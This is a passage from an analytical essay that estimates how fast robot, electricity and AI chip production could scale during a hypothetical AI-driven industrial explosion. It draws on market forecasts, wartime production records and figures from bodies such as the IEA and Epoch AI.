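
| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth during | Doubling time during |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 6 months |
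| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 times | 5 months |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 times | 16 months |

A robot company can't order car companies to make robots, the way governments at war could order them to make tanks. But the profits from a robot that could replace most manual workers might be far larger than any wartime contractor's. Money and urgency don't remove the initial delay, since the rubber industry had both and still took four years to build from almost nothing.

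For their main scenario, Denain and Rivière suppose that demand surges at the end of 2027, when factories make about 200,000 humanoids a year. That starting point looks reasonable, because shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were equivalent to 64,000 a year and would pass 200,000 by the end of 2027 if they doubled every nine months. At wartime growth rates, output would reach 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière lower this estimate to account for limits on factories and reducers. They consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would require unusual luck and probably simple hands.

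Ordinary market forecasts are much lower. IDC (2026), a market-research firm, expects shipments of about 510,000 humanoids by 2030. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about demand. IDC forecasts what customers will buy if robots improve gradually, while Denain and Rivière ask how many robots factories could make if customers wanted as many as possible.

These estimates assume that ordinary human managers, engineers and workers do everything, and they leave out robots that help to build more robots. They are therefore a baseline that a superintelligence might well beat. It could coordinate the reducer makers, or redesign the robot around parts that are easier to get. It also needn't use only humanoids. In 2025 factories made about 570,000 robot arms, 81,000 four-legged robots and 33 million wheeled ones, mostly vacuum cleaners.

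At first, a shortage of machine tools for cutting and grinding gears would limit robot production more than a shortage of workers. Factories for 10 million humanoids a year need fewer than 200,000 people, and the world has plenty of workers. Robots could help build more robots by loading the machine tools all night, but they couldn't replace the tools. Their labour would matter much more later, when a hundred times as many factories needed millions of staff.

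### Magnets and export limits

Strong, light motors use magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron. Neodymium is a rare-earth metal. China does about 69% of the world's rare-earth mining and has about 90% of its magnet-processing capacity, according to Interesting Engineering. The Chinese government can therefore create a bottleneck by refusing export licences.

Limits on magnet supplies from China were among the unsolved problems with Tesla's Optimus robot in October 2026, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026). Motors can be made without rare-earth magnets, but these motors are usually heavier for the same torque, which is a serious drawback in an arm or a leg. Other countries can open mines and magnet plants, but these take years to build.

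A system based in China wouldn't face this problem, and it would have most of the world's robot makers and many of their suppliers nearby. But it would have less access to the most advanced AI chips, which come mainly from Taiwan. A rapid build-out would be easiest for a system that could trade with both sides, so governments on each side have some power to slow it down.

### Sixteen doublings to a billion

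A much larger estimate comes from the writer Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*. He calculates that converted car factories could make about a billion robots a year, perhaps within five years. The world makes about 90 million cars a year. At 1,500 kg each, that is 135 billion kg of machinery. If conversion wastes half of this capacity and a robot weighs 80 kg, the result is

135 billion × 0.5 / 80 ≈ 840 million robots a year

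Todd expects costs to fall as production grows and makers gain experience, a pattern called a learning curve. If each doubling of production cuts the unit cost by 20%, ten doublings cut it by almost 90%, from $100,000 to about $10,000. A large fall is believable because Unitree's average price fell by about 70% in two years, from roughly $85,000 to $25,000.

However, weight is a poor guide to how many robots a car plant could make, because most of a car's weight is in large, simple pieces such as body panels, whereas a humanoid has dozens of precision joints. Denain and Rivière compare factories by floor space instead. They estimate that a robot factory makes about 0.09 humanoids per square foot each year, and a car factory about 0.1 cars. On those figures, all the car plants in the world could make about 80 million humanoids a year, less than a tenth of Todd's estimate. The robot figure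 is uncertain because it comes from one American factory's production target, which it hasn't yet reached.

The joints are an even greater obstacle. If each robot has six planetary reducers, making a billion robots a year would require 6 billion reducers a year, or 2,000 times present output. Car plants couldn't supply these just by changing what they assemble. Todd acknowledges that some part might become a bottleneck, and says the expansion would probably take much longer if car factories were unsuitable.

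Going from 16,000 robots a year to a billion a year takes about 16 doublings (log₂ 62,500). From Counterpoint's forecast of 50,000 for 2026, it takes about 14.

| Growth in production | Doubling time | Time for 16 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 3.6 months | 5 years |
| Humanoids, 2022 to 2025 | 6 months | 8 years |
| American fighter planes in wartime | 8 months | 11 years |
| Twofold a year, as Tesla's car output often grew | 12 months | 16 years |

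The top row is a guess by Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, about an all-out effort run by people. In an exchange with Todd, he based it on American warplane production, which he thought had risen about tenfold in one to two years before slowing to a doubling each year. Todd roughly agreed about an effort run by people but pointed out that even wartime production hadn't kept up tenfold growth for five years.

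Kokotajlo expects a superintelligence to be far faster. He imagines it studying the records of every car and robot company, producing a plan within a week and converting enough factories in six months to make a million robots a year. Production would reach a billion a year within about a year of the superintelligence's arrival. His main evidence is that SpaceX seems to develop rockets about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin, although both companies face the same physics. He argues that many apparent bottlenecks must therefore come from poor management.

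The comparison with SpaceX is a fair reason to expect large gains from better direction, but not a billion robots in a year. That would take sixteen doublings in 12 months, or one every 23 days, and even a fast Chinese factory takes six months to build. At that pace, new factories wouldn't be ready in time to help build the next set, so the system would have to order nearly all the capacity at once, including 2,000 times as many planetary reducers. Kokotajlo also mentions molecular machines that could build things without factories. Nobody has made one, but if such machines are possible, the limits in this section don't apply to them.

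Todd guesses that a superintelligence could expand production two to ten times faster than people ever have. If wartime fighter production had grown that much faster, 16 doublings would have taken between one and five and a half years. An estimate near one year has the same problem with factories as Kokotajlo's, while one near five and a half years is easier to reconcile with what is known about building factories and making gears.

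An industrial explosion could begin with far fewer robots. If half of the 165 million people in the American labour force do physical work, and each robot replaces four of them, as in Binder's model, about 20 million robots could do all of that work. Making them would take two to four years at the production rates Denain and Rivière consider plausible for the end of 2030. This assumes that by then robots have hands that can do the work and joints that can withstand working all 8,760 hours of the year.

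## Batteries and electricity supply

Robots that work all 8,760 hours of the year are limited both by how much energy each can carry between charges and by how much electricity power stations and power lines can deliver to all of them. Better batteries ease the first limit but don't increase the electricity supply.

### How long a humanoid can work

Four battery properties matter for a mobile machine. Energy density, in watt-hours per kilogram, determines how long the machine can run on a battery of a given weight. Power density, in watts per kilogram, determines how hard it can work at any moment. The other two are charging time and cycle life, which is how many times the battery can be charged and discharged before it loses much of its capacity.

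Humanoids have plenty of power but not much energy. Atlas, a robot from the American company Boston Dynamics, weighs 90 kg and can carry 30 kg for long periods. Raising all of that by half a metre in one second takes

120 × 9.8 × 0.5 ≈ 590 watts

if no energy turns into heat. By comparison, the battery in Figure 03, the third humanoid from the company Figure, can charge at 2,000 watts, and lithium-ion batteries can usually deliver power at least as fast as they take it in.

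The Figure 03 battery holds 2.3 kilowatt-hours (kWh), enough for five hours at peak performance, according to Figure's *F.03 Battery Development*. That is an average draw of 460 watts. Boston Dynamics' *Atlas spec sheet* (2026) gives four hours of battery life, or two with heavy lifting. These are manufacturers' figures for new batteries, which would run down sooner as they aged.

Charging takes up a good part of a robot's day. A Figure 03 takes about 70 minutes to recharge at full speed, so it could work about 81% of the time. An Atlas doing heavy lifting would work for two hours and then charge for an hour and a half, so it would work 57% of the time. But Atlas can change its own battery in three minutes, which would raise its working time to 98%. This requires about 1.75 batteries per robot instead of one.

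Round-the-clock work also wears batteries out. A Figure 03 robot that recharged whenever it ran down would go through about 1,420 cycles a year. If its battery lasted 2,000 cycles, it would need a new one every 17 months. *Полностью твердотельные батареи CATL могут появиться уже в 2027 году* (2026) reports that a Chinese government plan for the battery industry aims to raise the life of lithium batteries to 15,000 cycles. Such a battery would last about ten years in the same robot.

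### Solid-state cells in 2026

In an ordinary lithium-ion cell, lithium moves between the electrodes through a liquid. An all-solid-state cell uses a solid instead, which could make it safer and let it store more energy. CATL, the world's largest maker of electric-car batteries, is aiming for 500 watt-hours per kilogram, about twice as much as good lithium-ion cells store today. With such cells, Figure 03 could run for ten hours on a battery that weighs the same as its current one.

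CATL has started trial production of solid-state batteries but still struggles to keep their solid parts in contact, according to Johnson (2026), in *CATL pushes ahead with 20 Ah solid-state EV batteries*. It plans small-scale production in 2027 and mass production around 2030. Its chairman, Robin Zeng, puts the technology at level 4 on a scale where level 9 means ready for mass production. He called the chance of a million vehicles using solid-state batteries by 2030 "very small", according to Gasgoo's *Solid-state battery tech at Level 4 now, Level 9 for mass production* (2026).

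Some rivals have earlier targets. UA.News' *CATL plans small-scale production of solid-state batteries in 2027* reports that Samsung SDI intends to start mass-producing solid-state batteries in the second half of 2027, and that Toyota plans a car with one in 2027 or 2028. Company targets for new batteries are weak evidence, and Zeng has little commercial reason to understate his own product.

Robots could adopt solid-state cells before cars do, because each robot needs far fewer of them. A million cars with 60 kWh batteries would use as many cells as 26 million humanoids. Zeng also worries about cost, because a mass-market car has to be cheap. If solid-state cells cost $1,000 per kWh, a car battery would cost $60,000. A humanoid's would cost $2,300, which is affordable in a $30,000 machine that does the work of several people.

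### Machines that don't need to carry their energy

Much industrial work needs no batteries. A robot arm that welds car bodies or loads a machine tool stays in one place, so it can run from a cable. A machine that moves along a fixed track can draw power from a rail. Binder expects the workforce of an automated economy to consist largely of arms on factory floors, self-driving excavators and cranes, and robot arms on mobile bases. Mobile machines in warehouses and factories are never far from a charger or a fresh battery.

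Heavy work at remote sites is harder to electrify. An excavator that uses 60 kilowatts on average over a ten-hour shift needs 600 kWh, as much as 260 humanoid robot batteries hold. At 250 watt-hours per kilogram, the cells alone would weigh 2.4 tonnes. An excavator can carry that weight, but somebody has to bring 600 kWh of electricity to the site every shift. Diesel is much easier to transport, because a kilogram of it does as much useful work in an engine as about 16 kg of such cells. Large electric mining shovels get their power through a trailing cable, which works because they stay near the same rock face for weeks.

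Battery life therefore affects how automated workplaces are designed more than it affects how much work machines can do. Short battery life is a serious drawback for a robot that has to walk through a forest all day, but a steelworks has few jobs like that.

### Batteries for a billion robots

A billion robots with 2.3 kWh batteries would need 2.3 billion kWh of storage. Denain and Rivière put the world's battery production at 2 billion kWh a year, so this is about 14 months' output. Making a billion robots would take far longer than that, and the batteries could be made over the same period. Even making 10 million humanoids a year, the top of the range that Denain and Rivière consider plausible for the end of 2030, would use only about 1% of current battery production.

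Replacing batteries would be a greater burden than supplying the first ones. If each battery lasted 2,000 cycles, a billion robots working around the clock would use up about 1.6 billion kWh of batteries a year, or four-fifths of present world output. If each lasted 15,000 cycles, they would use up about 0.2 billion kWh a year. Long-lasting batteries would therefore be more valuable than light ones for a very large robot workforce.

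### Electricity for the robots and for what they make

Todd puts the power use of Tesla's Optimus at about 0.3 kilowatts. A billion such robots running continuously would draw 300 gigawatts (GW). Over a year that comes to

300 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 2,600 terawatt-hours (TWh)

The world generated 32,402 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026), which draws on the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics. The table compares the robots with data centres and with the growth in renewable electricity that the IEA forecast in *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*.

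| | TWh a year | Share of world generation in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A billion robots at 0.3 kW | 2,600 | 8% |
| A billion robots at Figure 03's 0.46 kW | 4,000 | 12% |
| All data centres, 2025 | 485 | 1.5% |
| All data centres, 2030 (forecast) | 1,000 | 3% |
| Growth in renewable output each year to 2030 (forecast) | 1,000 | 3% |

A billion robots drawing 0.3 kilowatts each would use more than five times as much electricity as today's data centres, but less than three years of growth in renewable output could supply them.

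Robots would add less to electricity demand through their own use than through the extra goods they help produce. One robot uses about 2.6 megawatt-hours a year, while smelting a single tonne of aluminium takes about 14. Helping to make even one extra tonne a year would therefore add much more to demand than running the robot. If output doubles and electricity use per unit does not fall, the world will need another 32,000 TWh, compared with the 2,600 TWh needed to run the robots.

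### What data centres show about fast growth

Data centres are an early test of whether electricity supply can keep up with fast-growing demand. Their electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, and use by AI-focused centres grew by 50%, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but total use is still rising because more people use AI and because agents and video generators can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text query.

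The IEA tracked 93 purpose-built AI data centres whose capacity increased tenfold in 24 months, to 17 GW in September 2026, a doubling time of about seven months. But in its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the agency expects electricity use by all data centres to double only by 2030, to 1,000 TWh. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that AI facilities account for about three-quarters of the increase.

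The IEA says its forecast would be higher without shortages of power equipment and chips (see "The supply of computing power" on chips). Delays in grid connections are another obstacle. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, developers plan data centres that would need far more power than the local grids can now support at their peak, and the agency doesn't expect all of them to go ahead. The companies buying this power are among the richest in the world, so money alone evidently isn't enough to get electricity to a site quickly.

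### Waiting for turbines, transformers and power lines

A new power station needs generating equipment, a transformer to raise the voltage for long-distance transmission, and a transmission line. A delay in any of these can hold up the others. The table combines estimates for gas turbines from Noble's *5 year waits and rising costs*, for transformers from Power Magazine, for transmission lines from the IEA, and for renewable projects from TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030*.

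| Equipment or project | Usual time |
|---|---|
| Large gas turbine | More than 5 years |
| Small gas turbine | 18 to 36 months |
| Large power transformer | About 2.5 years |
| Transformer that connects a power station to the grid | About 2.8 years |
| Solar, wind or other renewable project | 1 to 5 years |
| Transmission line in a rich country | 4 to 8 years |

The transformer figures come from a 2025 survey, and waits for the largest units have since reached up to four years, according to pv magazine (2026). Nuclear reactors take longer. Builders in China often finish one in five or six years, but the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took about ten years each. Nuclear power can contribute to later doublings, but a reactor ordered at the start of an industrial explosion would probably be finished too late for the first.

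Most of the five-year wait for a gas turbine is spent in the order queue rather than in manufacturing. GE Vernova had 116 GW of orders waiting in the third quarter of 2026, Siemens Energy had 69 GW and Mitsubishi had 35 GW for its large turbines (Jaffe, 2026, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*). Manufacturers would have to deliver 44 GW a year to clear that backlog in five years, but customers ordered about 100 GW in 2025 alone. In S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), an executive at Mitsubishi's power division says the limit is the capacity of the whole supply chain rather than demand or capital.

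A rich buyer can get turbines sooner by paying more. S&P Global reports that Siemens Energy's customers are willing to pay extra for faster delivery. This helps a system that wants to outgrow its rivals, but it makes other customers wait longer, because world turbine output rises only when somebody builds more factories.

Manufacturers have been reluctant to do that. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the agency's April report, predicts that they will expand existing factories modestly and open few new ones. They have good reason to be cautious. Noble recalls that a turbine boom during the dot-com era ended in a collapse that left the industry with too much capacity. Manufacturers would build much more if they were certain that demand would double every year. A superintelligence with enough money to guarantee their orders could therefore remove part of the delay without inventing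 new technology.

A superintelligent system would still have to solve some harder problems. Turbine blades work in extremely hot gas, and Noble warns that because casting and coating them takes deep expertise, bringing in new suppliers too quickly could reduce quality and shorten component life. As with robot joints, testing how long new blades last would also take time.

Better organisation could help most with the grid. Projects totalling more than 2,500 GW are waiting for grid connections worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The agency estimates that up to 1,600 GW of this could connect in the near term if grid operators made better use of existing lines and changed the rules. For example, an operator could connect a factory early if its owner agreed to use less power during the few hours a year when the line is full. AI systems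 could plan these arrangements very well, but regulators and grid companies would still have to accept them.

### Going around the grid

Companies that don't want to wait for a grid connection can generate power on site. In the United States, many data-centre developers plan to burn natural gas. *The IEA Weighs in* reports that they have proposed 70 GW of on-site power, of which only 5.6 GW is under construction. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW to be supplying data centres by 2030.

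A data centre that leaves the grid loses the grid's backup, so it needs spare generators. The IEA estimates that a data centre needing 100 megawatts has to install between 130 and 170 megawatts of gas generators to keep running when one breaks down or demand jumps. These extra generators make the turbine shortage worse. Small turbines, which arrive in 18 to 36 months, are the best choice for a company in a hurry, but they also need a gas pipeline and a steady supply of fuel.

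A factory next to a solar farm with batteries needs no turbines, fuel or long transmission lines, but it must store enough electricity for the night. A robot that draws 0.3 kilowatts through a 14-hour winter night uses 4.2 kWh, so two full 2.3 kWh batteries would last it until morning. Supplying two batteries each to a billion robots would take 2.3 years of world battery production at the present rate. Large data centres need much more storage per site. The IEA's 93 AI centres will need about 50 GW when complete, and storing enough for a 14-hour night would take 0.7 billion kWh of batteries, about a third of a year's production.

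Land is another constraint, as Zeng acknowledged when discussing data centres run entirely on renewable energy. A system that could choose its location would favour sunny land with few neighbours, and factories are easier to move there than cities. It would still need permission to build and a way to bring in materials.

### How fast solar can build more solar

A solar panel's energy payback time is how long it takes to generate as much energy as its manufacture used. Most of the manufacturing energy goes into purifying silicon and forming it into crystals. Payback times matter because an economy that ran only on solar power would have to make new panels with energy from existing ones.

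Let *p* be the payback time in years and *f* the share of solar output that goes into making more panels. If new panels started work at once, solar output would grow at a rate of *f*/*p* a year. With a delay of *τ* years between using the energy and switching on the panels, growth follows the same equation as Binder's factories:

*g* = (*f*/*p*) e^(−*gτ*)

The table gives doubling times for a delay of six months.

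| Energy payback time | All output goes into new panels | Half the output goes into new panels |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 9 months | 15 months |
| 1 year | 12 months | 20 months |
| 2 years | 20 months | 37 months |

The middle column is a theoretical limit, because it leaves no electricity for anything else. As Shulman pointed out, the best panels today can generate the energy used to make them in less than a year in sunny places. A complete system would take longer, because it must also make up the energy used for frames, wiring, transformers, batteries and new factories. If these raised the time from one year to two, and half the output went to other uses, solar output would double about every three years.

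This limit matters little at first because other power stations can supply the energy. Solar panels generated 2,723 TWh in 2025. With a one-year energy payback time, making enough panels to double that would take the same amount of energy, or 8% of the world's electricity. After three doublings, solar would generate two-thirds as much electricity as all sources do today, and from then on it would have to supply most of the energy for its own expansion. The tenfold improvement in payback time that Shulman expects would therefore matter most in the later years of an industrial explosion.

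### What energy would do to the first decade

In Binder's model, electricity output doubles in 4.3 years and then again in 2.3 years. If world electricity generation doubled in 4.3 years, it would grow by an average of about 7,500 TWh each year. The IEA projects growth of about 1,200 TWh a year until 2035 if governments carry out their announced policies, which is less than a sixth of that rate.

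That acceleration is enormous but not absurd. The IEA expects solar output to rise by more than 600 TWh a year until 2030, or 22% of its 2025 level. At 22% a year, output doubles in about three and a half years. Solar is thus already growing at the pace Binder needs from the whole electricity supply, although it provides only 8% of the total and the IEA expects its percentage growth to slow. Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026) reports that Fatih Birol, the head of the IEA, projects the world will add 12,000 GW of generating capacity in the next ten years, compared with 5,000 GW in the last ten. Much of the new capacity will be solar and wind, which run at full power only part of the time.

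Binder's model includes construction times but not the current queues for turbines, transformers and grid connections. Without fossil fuels, the model's doubling time for the whole economy would be closer to two years than one. Coal and gas could last much longer than cheap oil, so the main reason to stop burning them would be the climate.

The table shows how these differences would affect electricity supply over ten years. The second and last rows use Binder's first two doublings, then one every year. The third row uses the same first two doublings, then one every two years. Its figure is probably too high for an economy without fossil fuels, because the first two doublings would also be slower.

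| Path | Electricity supply after ten years (2025 = 1) |
|---|---|
| IEA projection | 1.4 |
| Binder's path, starting three years late | 5 |
| Binder's path, slower after the second doubling | 13 |
| Binder's path | 42 |

A three-year delay makes a very large difference within the decade, but even the delayed path is far above the IEA's. Energy would therefore delay an industrial explosion but not block it. Every step in building solar farms, batteries and transformers is quick enough for output to double several times in ten years. Sunlight would run short only much later, as discussed in "Whether growth would speed up later, and what would finally stop it".

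A single fast-growing system would have more time than the whole economy before electricity held it back. Suppose its factories and data centres use 1% of the world's electricity and double every year, while supply doubles every 4.3 years. If the system can buy up to 20% of the total, the formula for bottlenecks gives

log₂ 20 / (1 − 1/4.3) ≈ 5.6 years

before it runs short. If the whole economy tried to double every year and could produce 1.5 times as much with today's electricity, it would run short after about nine months.

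The system could probably afford to outbid other customers for electricity. At 10 cents per kWh, Todd's robot uses 3 cents' worth of electricity an hour, so even a tenfold price rise would add only 27 cents to the cost of an hour's work worth perhaps $30. Aluminium makers couldn't absorb that rise, because the electricity for one tonne would cost $14,000, several times what the metal sells for. Building generating capacity for one robot would cost only $900, at the $3,000 per kilowatt that Noble gives for gas turbines.

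High prices would therefore hurt households and heavy industry long before they stopped the robots. The robots' makers would also bear part of the cost, because they need aluminium and steel. Households can vote, and the IEA reports that communities are already opposing data centres over electricity prices and the environment, though it finds that data centres don't necessarily raise prices. If a government capped the system's share at 5% instead of 20%, the 5.6 years would shorten to three. The system would then have to build its own power stations much earlier, or move to a country that let it buy more.

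## The supply of computing power

A data centre with plenty of electricity still needs chips. Computing power limits how many AI workers can run at once, and so how fast a system could design factories, direct robots and do business. It also limits how much thought can go into each decision, and Patel expects more thought per decision to be one of an AI firm's main advantages over a human one. On a fixed set of chips, giving every worker ten times as much thought leaves room for only a tenth as many workers.

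### How many workers the chips could run

A language model produces text one token at a time. Each token takes about two operations for every active parameter, meaning every stored number that the model uses for that token. The number of AI workers that a stock of chips can support is therefore

workers = chips × speed × utilisation / (2 × active parameters × tokens per second)

Speed is the number of operations a chip can do per second at its peak, and utilisation is the share of that peak it reaches in practice. Take ten million chips that each do 10^15 operations a second at 30% utilisation. If they run a model with 10^12 active parameters at 10 tokens a second, they support

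10^7 × 10^15 × 0.3 / (2 × 10^12 × 10) = 150 million workers

At 10% utilisation the figure is 50 million. Ten tokens a second is close to the speed of human thought, which Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* puts at about 380 words a minute, or eight tokens a second.

The real stock of chips is larger. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures it in equivalents of the H100, the Nvidia chip most widely used in 2023 and 2024. It does about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at 8-bit precision. Companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and about 16 million were probably running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The total sold grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that pace, about 40 million would be running in December 2026.

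The other inputs are less certain. Epoch AI assumes utilisation of 5% to 30% and estimates that GPT-5 had between 50 and 300 billion active parameters. AI systems also tend to need more tokens than a person would. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens to do work that takes a person an hour, so matching a person's speed would take about 30 to 280 tokens a second.

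| Chips | Operations per second | Utilisation | Active parameters | Tokens per second | AI workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10^15 | 30% | 1 trillion | 10 | 150 million |
| 10 million | 10^15 | 10% | 1 trillion | 10 | 50 million |
| 40 million | 2 × 10^15 | 10% | 300 billion | 10 | 1.3 billion |
| 40 million | 2 × 10^15 | 10% | 1 trillion | 10 | 400 million |
| 40 million | 2 × 10^15 | 10% | 1 trillion | 100 | 40 million |

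The last three rows assume that every AI chip in the world runs the same model and nothing else. Each worker runs day and night, so it covers the hours of about four full-time employees, but only for tasks the model can do.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI could run about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing the same computing power by an estimate of what a human brain uses gives only about 100,000. The formula is therefore more useful for showing what would change the number of workers than for counting them.

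Binder's model assumes a server with eight chips replaces about 130 office workers, or 16 per chip. At that rate, 5 million chips could do the mental work of half the American labour force. If software could do these jobs, existing chips could replace a very large number of people.

### Why memory keeps chips waiting

Chips often reach only a tenth of their peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory. At 8-bit precision, each parameter takes one byte and needs two operations per token. A chip that served one conversation at a time would therefore do 6.7 trillion operations a second, or 0.3% of its peak, and faster arithmetic wouldn't speed it up. HotHardware's *d-Matrix Claims 20x Bandwidth Density Over NVIDIA Rubin In New Chip* describes this stage as strictly limited by memory bandwidth, the rate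 at which a chip can read its memory.

Operators reduce the waste by serving many conversations together, so the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for all of them. An H100 would have to serve about 300 conversations at once to keep its arithmetic circuits busy.

Long tasks make that difficult. The model keeps a numerical record of each conversation, called a cache, and has to read it for every new token. Suppose a model's parameters fill 1,000 gigabytes, and the chips have another 1,000 gigabytes free. If each cache takes 10 gigabytes, only 100 conversations fit, a third of the number needed. The chips also read twice as much data for each round of tokens, which halves the speed. Together, these two limits cap utilisation at about 17%. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, notes that long agent conversations force operators to move part of the cache to slower memory.

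*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) rates chips by their memory and how fast they exchange data, as well as by their arithmetic. Its index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once when each conversation already contains 262,000 tokens. By this measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia's GB300 can serve eight times as many requests as its older H200, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

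That pace probably won't last, because the next generation, Vera Rubin, should improve on the GB300 by a factor of only about 2.2. The index also describes what the hardware could do with good software. When Epoch AI tested a GB300 with the model Kimi K3, it reached about half the predicted speed.

### From lithography to a working chip

Production starts with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on discs of silicon called wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns. Chipmaking tools in general now take up to eight months to arrive, compared with three to six months before, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. By July 2026 TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first estimated.

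A fabrication plant then builds up the circuits in a cleanroom, layer by layer. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced chip output in 2025, so AI companies had plenty of room to outbid makers of phones and laptops. In 2026 nearly all the main AI chips moved to TSMC's 3-nanometre lines. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports a SemiAnalysis forecast that AI would use 86% of those lines' capacity in 2027, up from just under 60% in 2026. Moving a quarter of the phone industry's share to AI would yield about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Once AI chips fill the lines, further growth requires new plants or better designs.

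The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that it can read very quickly. Three companies make it: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. AI chips already used more than 90% of the supply in 2025, so outbidding other customers would add little. Memory makers can convert ordinary production lines, but high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary memory, and the newest kind may take nearly four times as much. Memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025, according to Epoch AI.

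Packaging joins the processor and the memory. TSMC's method sets them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which allows far more connections than an ordinary circuit board. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* identifies packaging as the first major bottleneck of the AI boom, in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC's packaging capacity grew from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. Tom's Hardware reports a figure of over 106,000 for 2026 and a target of 227,000 for 2027. However, Nvidia's Blackwell chips reportedly take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long.

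Finally, the package sits on a substrate, a board of many precisely stacked circuit layers that connects it to the rest of the server. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Substrate shortages emerge as AI chip market's new bottleneck* reports that Intel couldn't meet all the demand for its server processors in the third quarter of 2026 because it had too few substrates.

Memory seems to be the scarcest input at the end of 2026. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* forecast that the shortfall in packaging would shrink from about 20% to 10% during the year, but that AI chips would stay just as hard to get because memory was short. Kim's *AI spending surge could trigger unprecedented memory chip shortage, KB Securities warns* reports the brokerage's prediction that available memory could "effectively run out" in 2027. KB Securities was also arguing that memory makers' shares were too cheap, so its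 forecast deserves some caution.

The slowest step is building new plants, especially the cleanrooms for processors and memory, which take years. Substrate plants, which are simpler, take years too. Samsung Electro-Mechanics announced two expansions in September 2026, one in Korea that should start production in September 2028 and one in Vietnam that should start in June 2030.

Chipmakers have also been slow to decide to build. The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's investment didn't pass its earlier peak until 2025. As with gas turbines, a rich buyer could remove this hesitation by guaranteeing orders. Customers are already helping to pay for Samsung Electro-Mechanics' expansion, and Nvidia is providing billions of dollars for a packaging company in Taiwan, according to The Standard's *AI boom turns chip packaging into the next battleground for semiconductors*. The Korean substrate plant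 will still take two years to build.

A chip also takes time to pass through existing plants. The finished product ships about 16 weeks after the processor leaves the fabrication plant, and installing it in a data centre can take a few weeks to three months.

### How fast the total can grow

Despite these shortages, Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate it doubles every nine months, whereas Binder expects an automated economy to double in a year. Part of the growth comes from better chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, predicted that chip efficiency would improve 1.35-fold a year and production 1.65-fold, which together give about 2.25-fold, slightly less than the actual growth.

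The industry achieved this while it was small enough to take capacity from other products and money from profitable parent companies. Both sources are running out. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft invested $230 billion, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*. All except Microsoft now invest more than their operations bring in.

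One system's computing power could grow faster than the world's total for a while if it took a larger share. OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that five cloud companies hold 71% of that compute, so the owners would have to agree. If two companies that together held 20% of the total quadrupled their compute every year while the world's supply tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the industry. Epoch AI calculates that to keep quadrupling, investment would have to more than double every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. That would be possible only if AI had already made the whole economy grow much faster.

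Governments could also cut off a system's supply, although some chips get past export controls. Trade figures are consistent with smugglers having moved more than $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But that is about 1% of what the five American companies invested in a single quarter of 2026, so smuggling would be a poor basis for rapid growth.

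### More work from the same chips

Better algorithms can raise the number of AI workers without new hardware. When GPT-3.5 came out in late 2022, a million tokens cost $20. By March 2025, a million tokens from a better model cost $0.04, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports. The price fell roughly tenfold a year. Since the hardware for running models was growing 2.5-fold a year, the number of AI workers of a given ability could grow about 25-fold a year.

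That figure applies only to workers whose ability stays the same. Companies usually move to more capable models, which use more computing power and generate longer reasoning. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

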